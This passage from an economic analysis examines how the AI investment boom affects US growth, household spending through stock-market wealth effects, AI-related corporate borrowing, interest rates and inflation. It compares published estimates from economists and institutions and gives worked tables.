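The economist Byron Gangnes of the University of Hawaiʻi estimated that without AI investment and the rise in share prices, US growth over the past year would have been lower by between a little over half a percentage point and just over one point. His estimate accounts for the fact that much of the equipment is imported, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). He mentioned as a further possibility that the boom may have displaced other construction and business investment, so his range probably doesn't subtract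 that. Even the low end is about twice Furman's average annual effect for the same two influences.

Bivens reached a similar total of a little under one percentage point, with about 0.4 points from AI investment and the rest from stock wealth. He added up the two effects without a model of how interest rates would respond. He thought that without AI spending, unemployment would probably have risen but the economy would not necessarily have been in recession.

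Klein's estimate of 0.2–0.3% for the second quarter of 2025 is close to Furman's 0.3% partly by coincidence. Klein did not model how the rest of the economy would adjust, and the buildout was much smaller then.

In late 2025 the consultancy Oxford Economics projected in *US Digital Tech Investment Could Drive Stronger GDP Growth* that GDP would grow by 2.3% in 2026 if technology investment stayed constant as a share of GDP, and by about 3% if it surged as it had in the 1990s. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is several times larger than the buildout's effect in any year of Furman's simulation. Oxford's category of investment is broader than Furman's, and a 1990s-style surge may be steeper than the path he assumed. The constant-share scenario also still includes AI investment, because technology investment was already high when 2026 began.

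Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use a different kind of model to calculate how large a productivity boom would be consistent with the investment expected through 2027. They note that the five largest technology companies spent $380 billion in 2025 and may go bankrupt unless their profits grow to match such spending. The calculation helps explain what the companies are betting on, but it doesn't measure how the spending has affected the economy so far.

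Furman, Gangnes and Bivens all disagree that the United States would have been in recession without AI. The economy grew by about 2% in 2025. Subtracting a full percentage point, near the top of their estimates, would have left growth of about 1%, slow enough for unemployment to rise but still well above zero.

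## How rising AI share prices add to consumer spending

In Furman's simulation, gains in AI share prices added about as much to GDP as the data centers did. When share prices rise, households that own shares feel richer and spend a little more, which economists call the wealth effect. This effect probably added about 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth in 2025 and 2026, though the estimates depend heavily on how much people spend of each dollar they gain.

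The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose around 80% from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), a study for the French central bank, gives several reasons why such gains raise spending. Households expect to have more money over their lifetimes, so they can afford to spend more now. They can also borrow more easily and need to save less for emergencies.

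### From share gains to spending

The marginal propensity to consume out of wealth is the increase in a household's yearly spending when its wealth rises by one dollar:

extra yearly spending = marginal propensity to consume × rise in wealth

Suppose a couple own $500,000 of shares and the price rises by 20%, which makes them $100,000 richer. If they spend an extra 2.7 cents a year for each dollar of added wealth, their spending rises by $2,700 a year. They don't have to sell any shares, because they can save less of their pay. At the same rate, a gain of $1 trillion across the whole country would raise spending by $27 billion a year, or a little under 0.1% of GDP.

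The couple keep spending the extra $2,700 as long as their shares hold their value, but this adds to growth only when their spending first rises. If share prices then stay flat, the wealth effect eventually stops contributing to growth, even if the market is at a record high. AI investment also contributes to growth only while it is rising.

### The Banque de France study

Bigot and Espic used an error-correction model to study why US consumption grew by 2.1% in 2025 despite tariffs, inflation and uncertainty. The model assumes that consumption has a long-run relationship with income and wealth and moves back toward it after a disturbance. For example, if rising wealth lifts the long-run level to 1% above current spending, and households close a tenth of the gap each quarter, consumption grows by an extra 0.1% in the first quarter.

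The model also includes income, government transfers such as pensions, household credit, unemployment and the S&P 500 as short-run influences on spending. Bigot and Espic estimated it on quarterly data from 1990 to 2019, then used it to calculate how much each factor contributed to later consumption growth. They found that rising household wealth accounted for about half of consumption growth in 2025, or roughly one percentage point. Consumption is nearly 70% of GDP, so this is about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth.

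This estimate covers all household wealth, including houses and shares unrelated to AI. In November, Chinn wrote on Econbrowser that it was based on households spending about 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. Bigot and Espic give no such number. The 2.7 cents matches a result for all wealth in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025), a Federal Reserve study that influenced Bigot and Espic's method.

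One percentage point of consumption growth was about $210 billion in 2025. If households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of total wealth, their wealth would have had to rise by nearly $8 trillion after inflation to produce that much spending, which is plausible after such a strong year for shares. But Beach and colleagues' estimate for shares alone is a little over 1 cent. At 1.2 cents, the same spending would require a gain of more than $17 trillion in share wealth. So "half of consumption growth" probably overstates the effect of share prices, and certainly overstates the effect of AI shares.

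### Estimates for AI shares

Pantheon Macroeconomics looked only at the "Magnificent Seven": Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reports Pantheon's estimate that households' holdings of these shares rose by $3.8 trillion in 2025. Pantheon concluded that AI investment and the wealth effect from technology shares together probably accounted for a third of GDP growth in late 2025. The table separates the two, using Pantheon's growth rate of 2.2% over the four quarters of that year.

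| | Contribution (percentage points) | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure | About 0.4 | Nearly a fifth |
| Wealth effect from technology shares | 0.3 | About 14% |
| Total | About 0.7 | About a third |

Pantheon's figure for investment is far below the 56% that Wood calculated for the same four quarters, presumably because Pantheon subtracted imports. Pantheon estimates that the wealth effect raised consumption by 0.4 points. That is about $85 billion of spending from a $3.8 trillion gain in wealth, or 2.2 cents for each dollar gained.

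Goldman Sachs reached a similar result for the following year. In a note to clients on October 26, 2026, its chief economist, Hatzius, estimated that the AI wealth effect had added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year, or 0.25% of GDP, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (2026). He expected the boost to fade gradually over the next year if shares performed fairly well, and faster if AI shares kept falling.

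These figures are easier to reconcile with the Banque de France result than they first appear. Bivens noted in his slides that AI-related companies accounted for only about 50–60% of the rise in US share prices since 2022. If rising share prices had produced the whole wealth effect in 2025, and AI companies had accounted for 55% of it, AI would have added about 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth through this effect. Counting the part of the wealth effect that came from house prices and other assets would lower that figure toward the Pantheon and Goldman estimates.

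No list of shares exactly captures the gains due to AI. The Magnificent Seven include Apple and Tesla, whose prices depend on much besides AI, and leave out Oracle and many chip companies. Even Microsoft's shareholders would have made some money without AI.

### How much households spend per dollar

Beach and colleagues estimated the propensity with a simple equation:

consumption = *a* × (income − transfers) + *b* × wealth + transfers

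Here *b* is the marginal propensity to consume out of wealth, and the equation assumes that households spend all their transfers. With data from 1964 to 2011, *b* was about 3.5 cents per dollar. After that, the equation predicted much more spending than took place. When the economists allowed *b* to change in 2012, it fell from 3.3 to 2.7 cents.

They attribute most of this fall to rising inequality. They estimate that the highest-income fifth of households spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else spends 7.5 cents. If the top fifth own 70% of all wealth, the average is 2.8 cents (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 7.5). The average falls as the top fifth's share of wealth rises.

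A weakness of such estimates is that share prices and spending can rise together for other reasons. Good economic news makes investors pay more for shares and also makes families readier to buy a car. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing places within the United States. When the national market rises, areas whose residents own a lot of shares gain the most. Employment and pay rose in those areas, particularly in businesses that serve local customers, but employment in industries that sell to the rest of the country did not. This is what one would expect if local shareholders were spending more. The results imply that households spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each dollar their shares gain, and are the best evidence here that share gains cause extra spending.

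Other analysts use higher and lower figures. In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Bivens calls 2 cents per dollar of gains the standard estimate for shares. The accounting and consulting firm RSM calculated 0.8 cents in June 2026, and Bernard Yaros of Oxford Economics estimated 5 cents (Fortune, 2025). The table applies each estimate to Pantheon's figure for the gain, $3.8 trillion, with GDP at about $31 trillion.

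| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Extra yearly spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 0.8 | $30 billion | 0.1% |
| Beach and colleagues, shares only | About 1.2 | $46 billion | 0.15% |
| Bivens | 2 | $76 billion | 0.25% |
| Beach and colleagues, all wealth since 2012 | 2.7 | $103 billion | 0.33% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Yaros, in Fortune | 5 | $190 billion | 0.6% |

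The lowest and highest estimates both look doubtful. RSM took two numbers from Beach and colleagues, 0.65 cents for the top fifth of households and 1.49 cents for everyone else, and averaged them, weighted by share ownership. But these numbers already take ownership into account. The 0.65 is the top fifth's 0.8 cents multiplied by the roughly four-fifths of shares it owned, and the 1.49 is the other households' 7.5 cents multiplied by the remaining fifth. RSM should have added them, which gives 2.1 cents.

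Yaros's estimate of 5 cents per dollar appears alongside a claim that implies a smaller effect, that a 1% rise in stock wealth raises consumer spending by 0.05%. RSM's figures suggest that households owned about $56 trillion of shares and mutual funds in late 2025, so a 1% rise would add $560 billion to their wealth. Consumption was about $21 trillion, so a 0.05% increase would be $10.5 billion, or less than 2 cents per dollar of added wealth. If the percentages are right, Oxford's estimate is close to the one Bivens uses.

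Without these two, the range is roughly 1 to 3 cents, which puts the wealth effect of the $3.8 trillion gain at 0.1% to 0.4% of GDP. Pantheon's estimate is in the upper half of this range.

### Who owns the shares

The top fifth of households by income own 87% of shares and mutual funds, according to RSM, which concluded that they also do 75% of the extra spending when the market rises. But Beach and colleagues actually estimated that the top fifth spend 0.8 cents of each dollar they gain, while other households spend 7.5 cents. At those rates, each dollar of market gains would add about 0.7 cents of spending by the top fifth (0.87 × 0.8) and about 1 cent by other households (0.13 × 7.5), so the top fifth would account for only about 40% of the extra spending.

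That is probably too low, because the 7.5 cents applies to all the wealth of households below the top fifth, and many of them hold most of their wealth in a house. Beach and colleagues found that people spend about 5 cents per dollar of housing wealth. A gain in a retirement account may affect a middle-income family's spending much less than a gain in the value of its home.

Ownership also helps explain a disagreement about whether the wealth effect is getting stronger. Beach and colleagues concluded that a given change in share prices now affects spending less than it used to. Mitra and Rapach's Atlanta Fed study, *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), found that consumption had become more responsive to stock wealth, and Bigot and Espic also found a growing influence. People may spend less of each dollar gained, but they own many more dollars of shares. Econbrowser's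 *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) put shares and mutual funds at 31% of household net worth, compared with 26% in 2000, so a 10% rise in the market now increases household wealth by a larger percentage.

Bigot and Espic measure wealth's influence on consumption by comparing its contribution with those of income, credit and other factors. Their measure rises when share prices move more, even if households respond to each dollar of wealth as before. A rise is therefore better evidence of a larger market effect on consumption than of greater household sensitivity to markets.

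### How quickly households react

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that consumer spending begins to respond to share gains within a quarter but takes one to two years to respond fully, according to RSM. Gains in the spring of 2026 would therefore reach their full effect around late 2027. Many shareholders may wait to see whether a gain lasts before they spend more.

Pantheon compares share gains during 2025 with spending at the end of the same year. If households react slowly, some of the spending from those gains came in 2026, while some of the extra spending in 2025 came from gains in 2024. The two timing errors partly cancel when the market rises steadily for years. They matter more at a turning point, when households may still be responding to old gains after share prices have begun to fall.

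Estimates also differ in whether they include later rounds of spending. When a shareholder eats out more often, the restaurant's staff earn more and spend part of it. RSM estimated that a $7 trillion rise in share values since the third quarter of 2025 had directly added $53 billion to spending, or 0.17% of GDP. With later rounds included, its estimate was about 0.3% of GDP. Higher interest rates can offset some of this, as they do in Furman's simulation.

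### What a $10 trillion loss would do

Bivens calculated the effect of a fall in share prices in a few steps:

1. The US stock market's price was about 40 times companies' yearly earnings, well above its long-run average. He assumed that this ratio would fall to 30, a drop of a quarter.
2. Households owned about $40 trillion of shares. If the whole adjustment came from lower prices instead of higher earnings, they would lose $10 trillion.
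3. At 2 cents per dollar, they would spend $200 billion less a year, or about 0.65% of GDP.

He thought a loss of this size within a year would slow growth considerably but probably wouldn't cause a recession in an otherwise healthy economy. Relative to the economy, it would be about half as large as the losses in the housing and stock market crashes of 2006–2009. Half of those losses were in housing, where each dollar lost reduces spending at least twice as much as a dollar lost in stocks.

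The $10 trillion covers the whole stock market, not just AI companies. Bivens also noted that share prices could take more than a year to fall, which would spread out the effect. But households own more shares now. RSM put their holdings, including mutual funds, at about $63 trillion in mid-2026. A 25% fall would be nearly $16 trillion and, at 2 cents per dollar, would reduce spending by about $315 billion, or 1% of GDP.

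These calculations assume that a dollar lost reduces spending by as much as a dollar gained raises it. Furman makes nearly the same assumption, since the Fed's model is basically symmetric, though he expects a reversal to take effect faster. Chinn used 2.6 cents per dollar for both gains and losses, and calculated that the roughly $3 trillion loss in early November 2026 would lower consumption by $80 billion.

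A fall in share prices may hurt the economy more than a rise of the same size helps it. Bigot and Espic warn that banks could cut lending and households could lose confidence at the same time. Chinn adds that a disorderly fall would create uncertainty, which itself reduces spending. Neither source estimates the size of these effects, so the $200 billion is a reasonable estimate for an orderly decline but could be too low for a panic.

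### Why the 48% leaves this out

Wood's 48% includes only what companies invest. When a shareholder spends part of a gain on a new kitchen or a holiday, the national accounts record the kitchen as housing investment and the holiday as consumption. The gain itself is not part of GDP, because a higher share price doesn't mean anyone has produced more.

The wealth effect lowers Wood's estimate of AI investment's share of growth, because it raises total growth without raising AI investment. If it contributed 0.25 points to the 2.1% growth in the period he studied, growth without it would have been 1.85%. The same 1.0-point contribution from AI investment would then have been 54% of growth instead of 48%.

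The effect of rising share prices can also be larger than that of data center construction once imports are subtracted. In the earlier example, a $100 billion data center project added $27 billion to US production. A $1 trillion gain in share prices adds the same amount to consumer spending if households spend 2.7 cents of each dollar gained. Households buy imported goods too, but much of their money goes to things like rent, health care and restaurant meals, which Americans provide.

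By late 2026, data center spending above the earlier trend was directly adding about $110 billion a year to US production, but that amount had taken more than two years to build up. The $3.8 trillion stock gain in Pantheon's estimate added about $85 billion to consumer spending in a single year. If households had spent just over 1 cent of each dollar gained, though, the gain would have added only about $45 billion, and data center spending would probably have mattered more.

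Bivens thinks the wealth effect has so far been "a bigger deal" than AI investment. He also considers it more fragile, because investors may decide that most of the competing AI companies will never earn large profits. Even then, AI could make the economy much more productive if competition passed the benefits on to customers instead of shareholders.

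## How much of the spending is borrowed, and what that does to interest rates

The hyperscalers raised $223 billion in bond markets between January and early September 2026, by Wood's count, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 bonds equaled about 40% of the companies' capital expenditure over those months. Wood argued that this borrowing competes with governments for savings and makes long-term interest rates harder to contain. Investors have clearly made AI companies pay more to borrow. The borrowing has probably also raised US government bond yields somewhat, but energy prices, federal deficits and expected rate increases by the Fed look like more important causes.

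Until recently, these companies paid for most of their data centers out of their own income. The Fed's November report on financial stability, summarized in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), concluded that strong cash flows had limited the hyperscalers' borrowing until this year. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted in January that investment would outgrow those cash flows and that the companies would turn to debt.

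### How the borrowing totals fit together

Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 range from $132 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they cover different borrowers. The lowest, from the fund manager Vanguard and reported in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, includes only bonds that the five hyperscalers sold through July.

Goldman Sachs's count of all AI-related debt reached $489 billion by late July, according to CFi.CN's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). The hyperscalers issued about 40% of this directly, or roughly $196 billion. Free Press Journal reported that Alphabet raised another $29 billion in August, which brings the hyperscalers' total to $225 billion, almost exactly Wood's figure. The other $293 billion in Goldman's count came from companies other than the hyperscalers. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nvidia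 and the rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had each sold $25 billion of bonds by mid-July.

Vanguard's total is about $64 billion below Goldman's figure for the hyperscalers at nearly the same date. Vanguard's total may leave out bonds in other currencies, because Vanguard compares the bonds with the supply of US investment-grade debt (bonds that rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default). Ma says the companies have been selling bonds in other currencies because they have saturated the dollar market.

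The Fed's total of more than $680 billion by October covers debt linked to "advanced computing", whoever issued it. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed's total includes public bonds and securities that only large institutions may buy, but excludes placements negotiated with a few investors. The article also cites a market estimate of $599 billion, which is lower even though it came out a month later, so the two must define AI debt differently.

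| Estimate | Amount | Period in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | $132 billion | January to July | Bonds of the five hyperscalers |
| Wood, in Free Press Journal | $223 billion | January to early September | Hyperscaler bonds |
| Goldman Sachs, in CFi.CN | $489 billion | January to late July | All AI-related debt |
| Market estimate, in EconoTimes | $599 billion | Published in late November | AI-related debt, probably including riskier bonds |
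| Federal Reserve, in EconoTimes | Over $680 billion | January to October | Debt for advanced computing, without directly negotiated placements |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count the same bonds several times. Estimates of AI's share of the investment-grade market also differ in what they count. Vanguard gets 11% by dividing the bonds of five companies by all investment-grade debt, including that of banks. The Fed gets 31% by dividing the bonds of all AI borrowers by the debt of nonfinancial companies alone.

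### The main ways of borrowing

The amounts below come from Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, in which Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, mapped the AI debt outstanding in August 2026. The total is the sum of those amounts.

| Type of debt | Amount outstanding |
|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans for particular projects and data centers | $250 billion |
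| Private credit | $200 billion (a rough estimate) |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
| Loans secured by chips and similar equipment | $35 billion |
| Total | $1,065 billion |

A company that sells bonds borrows from many investors at once, and those investors can resell the bonds at publicly visible prices. Amazon borrowed $25 billion this way in July 2026. It owes the money whether or not the data centers it builds are profitable.

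In private credit, investment funds or insurers negotiate a loan directly with a borrower. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion of debt to buy computing equipment for the AI laboratory Anthropic. Such loans are rarely traded, so outsiders have no market price to watch for signs of trouble.

A special-purpose company exists only to own one asset or project and to borrow against it. According to BIS, an international organization of central banks, several investors typically put in equity, the company borrows the rest, and the hyperscaler keeps a minority stake and commits to using the data center for years. Van Nieuwerburgh's example is Meta's Hyperion, a data center project of about 2 gigawatts that costs around $30 billion. Meta owned all of it at first, then sold 80%. Columbia Business School describes a Meta-linked project, probably the same one, with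 financing of roughly $27 billion.

Anthropic leases the equipment in the $35 billion deal from a special-purpose company, which uses the payments to service its debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, the special-purpose company would sell the chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if they sell for less than the remaining debt. Epoch AI explains that such a promise makes the loan cheaper without requiring the supplier to provide the money itself.

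Outside financing can put a lot of debt on a building even when the whole project carries little. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200-megawatt campus, the building and power infrastructure cost about $2.6 billion of the $8.2 billion total. If a developer borrows 75% of that and the hyperscaler pays cash for the computers, debt is only 24% of the whole project. The building's lenders still depend on a single tenant, and if the building lost more than 25% of its value, it would be worth less than the loan.

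Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers' additional computing needs would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with debt funding about 40% of that. Morgan Stanley expected about $800 billion to come from private credit and only $200 billion from corporate bonds. Wood counts $331 billion of bonds already sold by the hyperscalers in the first 20 months of that period, so they have borrowed on their own credit much more than Morgan Stanley expected.

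### Promises that do not appear as debt

The Fed also counted commitments that companies do not record as debt. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of other commitments (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). These other commitments include contracts to pay for a product whether or not the buyer uses it, and guarantees that an asset will keep a certain value. The figures cover Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Broadcom and Nvidia through the second quarter of 2026.

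Fed governor Michael Barr expected the debt on the same seven companies' balance sheets to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. Adding that to the $3 trillion gives $3.8 trillion. The Bank of England's estimate of the hyperscalers' total exposure, including their debt, was similar at just over $4 trillion, though it does not cover exactly the same companies.

The $3 trillion isn't equivalent to $3 trillion of debt, partly because the Fed adds up future payments without discounting them. If a company agrees to pay $1 billion at the end of each year for 15 years, the payments add up to $15 billion. But at a 6% interest rate, the company could cover them all by setting aside about $9.7 billion today, which is the better figure to compare with a bond.

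*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the $3 trillion total from the seven companies' filings. Most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a data center campus in Ohio, could cost it up to $105 billion, but only if a tenant became insolvent or failed to pay. The guarantee shrinks over 20 years.

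Adding these commitments to other totals can count the same money twice. An order for chips becomes capital expenditure when the chips arrive, so forecasts of future spending already include it. A developer can also borrow for construction against a hyperscaler's signed lease. The loan then appears in the debt figures, and the lease appears in the Fed's $3 trillion.

These promises still make it harder for companies to cut back. A hyperscaler can postpone a data center it planned to build itself, but it must pay rent on a leased one even if it no longer needs the space. Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that such arrangements change the risk without eliminating it.

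### Which companies have to borrow

How much a company must raise from investors depends on several flows of cash:

money to raise = capital expenditure + dividends + share buybacks + debt repayments − operating cash flow − savings used

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs. A company may have to borrow even if its operating cash flow exceeds its capital expenditure, because it also pays its shareholders. It may also borrow before it needs to, for example because interest rates are low.

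Bond sales are an unreliable measure of need, as Vanguard's figures show. The last column below is bond sales divided by capital expenditure. The 2026 row uses seven-twelfths of the year's expected spending as an estimate of spending through the end of July.

| Period | Hyperscaler bonds | Capital expenditure | Bonds as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 billion | $97 billion | 52% |
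| 2024 | $20 billion | $241 billion | 8% |
| 2025 | $93 billion | $416 billion | 22% |
| January to July 2026 | $132 billion | About $453 billion | 29% |

The share was highest in 2020, when operating cash flow covered most capital spending and interest rates were near zero. The companies probably sold many of their bonds that year because borrowing was cheap. So a 29% share in 2026, or about 40% using Wood's count, does not prove that debt paid for that fraction of the data centers. But the companies now have far less cash left over than in 2020. vedanjanam's *Financed Like Utilities* cites a Bank of America estimate that capital expenditure absorbs about 94% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow after dividends and buybacks, compared with a ten-year average near 40%.

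Oracle has to borrow because it spends more on capital expenditure than its operations bring in, by about $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. It has no business comparable to Google's advertising or Amazon's store to make up the difference. CFi.CN put Oracle's long-term debt at $149 billion, up from $96 billion a year earlier, and its cash at $31 billion. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

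Amazon's operations generated just enough cash to pay for its capital expenditure over a recent twelve-month period. They brought in $148.5 billion, and only about $1.2 billion was left after that spending, so Amazon could not have invested much more without borrowing. It had sold about $53 billion of bonds in 2026 by late July, more than twice as much as Oracle.

Alphabet has more choice than Oracle in how it raises money. It raised $84.75 billion in June by selling shares, including $10 billion worth to Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Its bond sales came to roughly $50 billion by the end of August, if the $20 billion that CFi.CN reported through July and the $29 billion in August are complete. Alphabet pays no interest on money raised by selling shares, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. Oracle's shares lost more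 than half their value between June and late July, so selling shares would have been much more expensive for Oracle.

Tech Jacks Solutions also quotes Epoch AI's finding that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was growing by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. If both rates continued, the companies would need rapidly increasing amounts of outside money. But the analysts whose forecasts Vanguard reports expect capital expenditure to level off after 2027. The next table compares those forecasts with two hypothetical paths for operating cash flow, both starting at $750 billion in 2026.

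| Year | Forecast capital expenditure | Left over if cash flow grows 23% a year | Left over if cash flow grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | −$27 billion | −$27 billion |
| 2027 | $1,080 billion | −$157 billion | −$255 billion |
| 2028 | $1,190 billion | −$55 billion | −$282 billion |
| 2029 | $1,150 billion | +$246 billion | −$152 billion |
| 2030 | $1,170 billion | +$547 billion | −$72 billion |

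With 23% growth, the hyperscalers would have a cash shortfall of about $240 billion over three years, before dividends and buybacks, and could then start repaying what they had borrowed. With 10% growth, they would have a shortfall every year, totaling almost $790 billion. As a group, they could probably borrow either amount, but with 10% growth they would keep adding to the supply of bonds until the end of the decade.

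Companies outside the group of five have fewer financing options. AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh described their financing in March. They contracted with hyperscalers for computing capacity, which in effect let them pay to use the larger companies' credit.

### What investors charge AI companies

A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays over what a government pays to borrow for the same length of time. Wood noted that spreads on the bonds of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had widened in recent months. Amazon had to offer an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points on the longest-dated part of its July bond. Investors placed orders for 2.5 times the bonds on sale, down from 3.2 times in March.

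Ma reports a similar decline for the hyperscalers as a group. According to Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, orders for their new bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July. For investment-grade bonds in general, the ratio of orders to bonds on offer fell by only about half a point.

The extra cost depends heavily on how long a company borrows. In August, Patterson and Mallaby compared two Meta bonds in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* One with a duration of about four years paid 0.41 percentage points more than a similar Treasury bond. The other, due in 2066, paid 1.4 to 1.8 points more than 30-year Treasuries, for a total of over 7%. Investors seem fairly sure that Meta can pay its debts for the next few years, but want much more compensation for lending until 2066.

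These higher spreads are unlikely to stop the largest companies from investing. An extra 0.2 percentage points on Amazon's $25 billion bond would cost $50 million a year, a tiny part of its operating cash flow. Weaker borrowers pay much more. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reported that some specialized data center companies had paid over 9%.

Other companies have hardly felt the effect. 樊 reports that the Fed found little change in investment-grade spreads overall and a slight increase for riskier bonds, with corporate spreads still below their long-run median. If AI bonds were using up the money available for corporate lending, spreads should have risen for other borrowers too. This pattern fits JPMorgan's explanation that investors are adjusting to a rapid increase in hyperscaler bonds. It also suggests that companies outside AI have been paying more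 to borrow mainly because Treasury yields have risen.

### Whether AI borrowing raises Treasury yields

The yield on 30-year Treasury bonds reached 5.31% in August 2026, the highest since 2007. By early October the 10-year yield, which influences the cost of mortgages and car loans, was also above 5.3%. Wood attributes this to tech companies and the government trying to borrow from the same investors. Many fund managers can buy either corporate or government bonds. When a manager switches from Treasuries to a higher-paying Meta bond, the government has to offer a higher yield to attract another buyer.

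Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view, suggesting in August that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones. He also planned for the Treasury to sell more short-term debt and use the money to buy back long-term bonds. Long-term yields then fell a little, but hopes of an end to the war with Iran had lowered oil prices at about the same time, so the fall is weak evidence of his plan's effect.

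One objection is that these sums are small compared with the Treasury market. Investors hold almost $32 trillion of tradable federal debt. The $223 billion of hyperscaler bonds equals only 0.7% of that, and the Fed's $680 billion is about 2%.

That comparison makes AI borrowing look too small, because investors already hold most of the $32 trillion. Each year the government needs buyers for the debt that finances its deficit of nearly $2 trillion. At the pace of the first ten months, AI borrowers would issue a little over $800 billion in 2026, or about 40% as much. This figure overstates the relative size of AI borrowing, since companies use some new bonds to repay old ones and investors can also sell Treasuries they already own. Even so, AI debt is clearly large enough to matter when measured against the year's new borrowing.

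The amount of debt is also an imperfect measure of AI's demand for savings. Suppose Alphabet builds a $10 billion data center. If it pays cash, it must sell $10 billion in financial assets or return less to shareholders, who then have less to invest elsewhere. If it issues bonds, investors supply the $10 billion. In both cases the data center uses $10 billion of savings, so interest rates might have risen even if the hyperscalers had never borrowed. Borrowing mainly changes which interest rates face upward pressure, because a 40-year corporate bond competes directly with long-term Treasuries.

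The demand for savings should continue if the AI buildout does. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in a September paper that the US buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. If 40% of that is borrowed, the borrowing will average about $515 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the current federal deficit.

Several other causes pushed yields up at the same time:

- The war with Iran raised energy prices, which added to inflation and led investors to expect higher interest rates from the Fed.
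- The federal government had to sell more bonds to cover its deficit.
- Mallaby thinks investors also wanted compensation for uncertainty about tariffs and economic policy.

Yields have also risen in Britain and France, neither of which has a data center boom on the American scale. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. It attributes the rise in Britain mainly to expected central bank rates, which had increased because of energy prices and resilient growth, and the rise in France more to political and budget problems. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also describes government yields at multi-year highs.

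International evidence can't rule out Wood's explanation, because savings move between countries and American companies also borrow in euros and pounds. The Bank of England thinks AI investment "may be contributing" to higher inflation-adjusted interest rates worldwide.

Total business borrowing is another reason for doubt. According to 樊, the Fed found that business debt was still slowly declining relative to GDP. AI companies were borrowing much more, so other businesses must have been borrowing less relative to the size of the economy, either because AI borrowers displaced them or because they had fewer projects to pay for. In both cases, businesses as a whole were not borrowing a growing share of national income. Inflation also lowered the ratio of debt to GDP, because it raises GDP but not the value of existing debts.

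The best available estimate comes from Furman's simulation, in which the data center buildout and rising AI share prices account for about 0.35 percentage points of the Fed's short-term interest rate. The effect on long-term yields may differ, and his model does not include the extra supply of 40-year bonds. An effect of a few tenths of a point would matter to someone taking out a mortgage, but AI would still be a secondary reason for a 10-year yield above 5%.

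Mallaby argues that Bessent has the problem backwards. The usual worry is that government deficits crowd out private investment, and the government is borrowing more than twice as much as the AI companies. Each borrower raises borrowing costs for the other, so the disagreement is partly about which of them should borrow less. Cutting the deficit by a quarter, or about $500 billion, would free more savings than the hyperscalers have raised in bonds this year.

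### Whether the spending is inflationary

Wood's second argument is that AI spending is inflationary for now because data centers need so many chips and so much electricity and other physical resources, though he expects AI to lower costs eventually. In June he wrote that nominal growth of 5.9% over the past year was "driven primarily by the still accelerating AI capex arms race", as Times of Oman's *AI spending boom may keep US inflation and interest rates elevated* (2026) reported.

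His own figures don't support the word "primarily". He calculates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point a year to real growth, which is about a sixth of the 5.9% nominal growth. Furman's narrower definition gives about 0.6 points, or a tenth. AI would have to add another two points by raising prices to explain even half of nominal growth.

A more modest version of the claim has better support. Federal Reserve economists found that AI demand had raised component prices enough to affect overall inflation. But most data center spending goes to imports, so much of the demand falls on factories abroad and affects what Americans pay for computers more than it affects their wages or rents.

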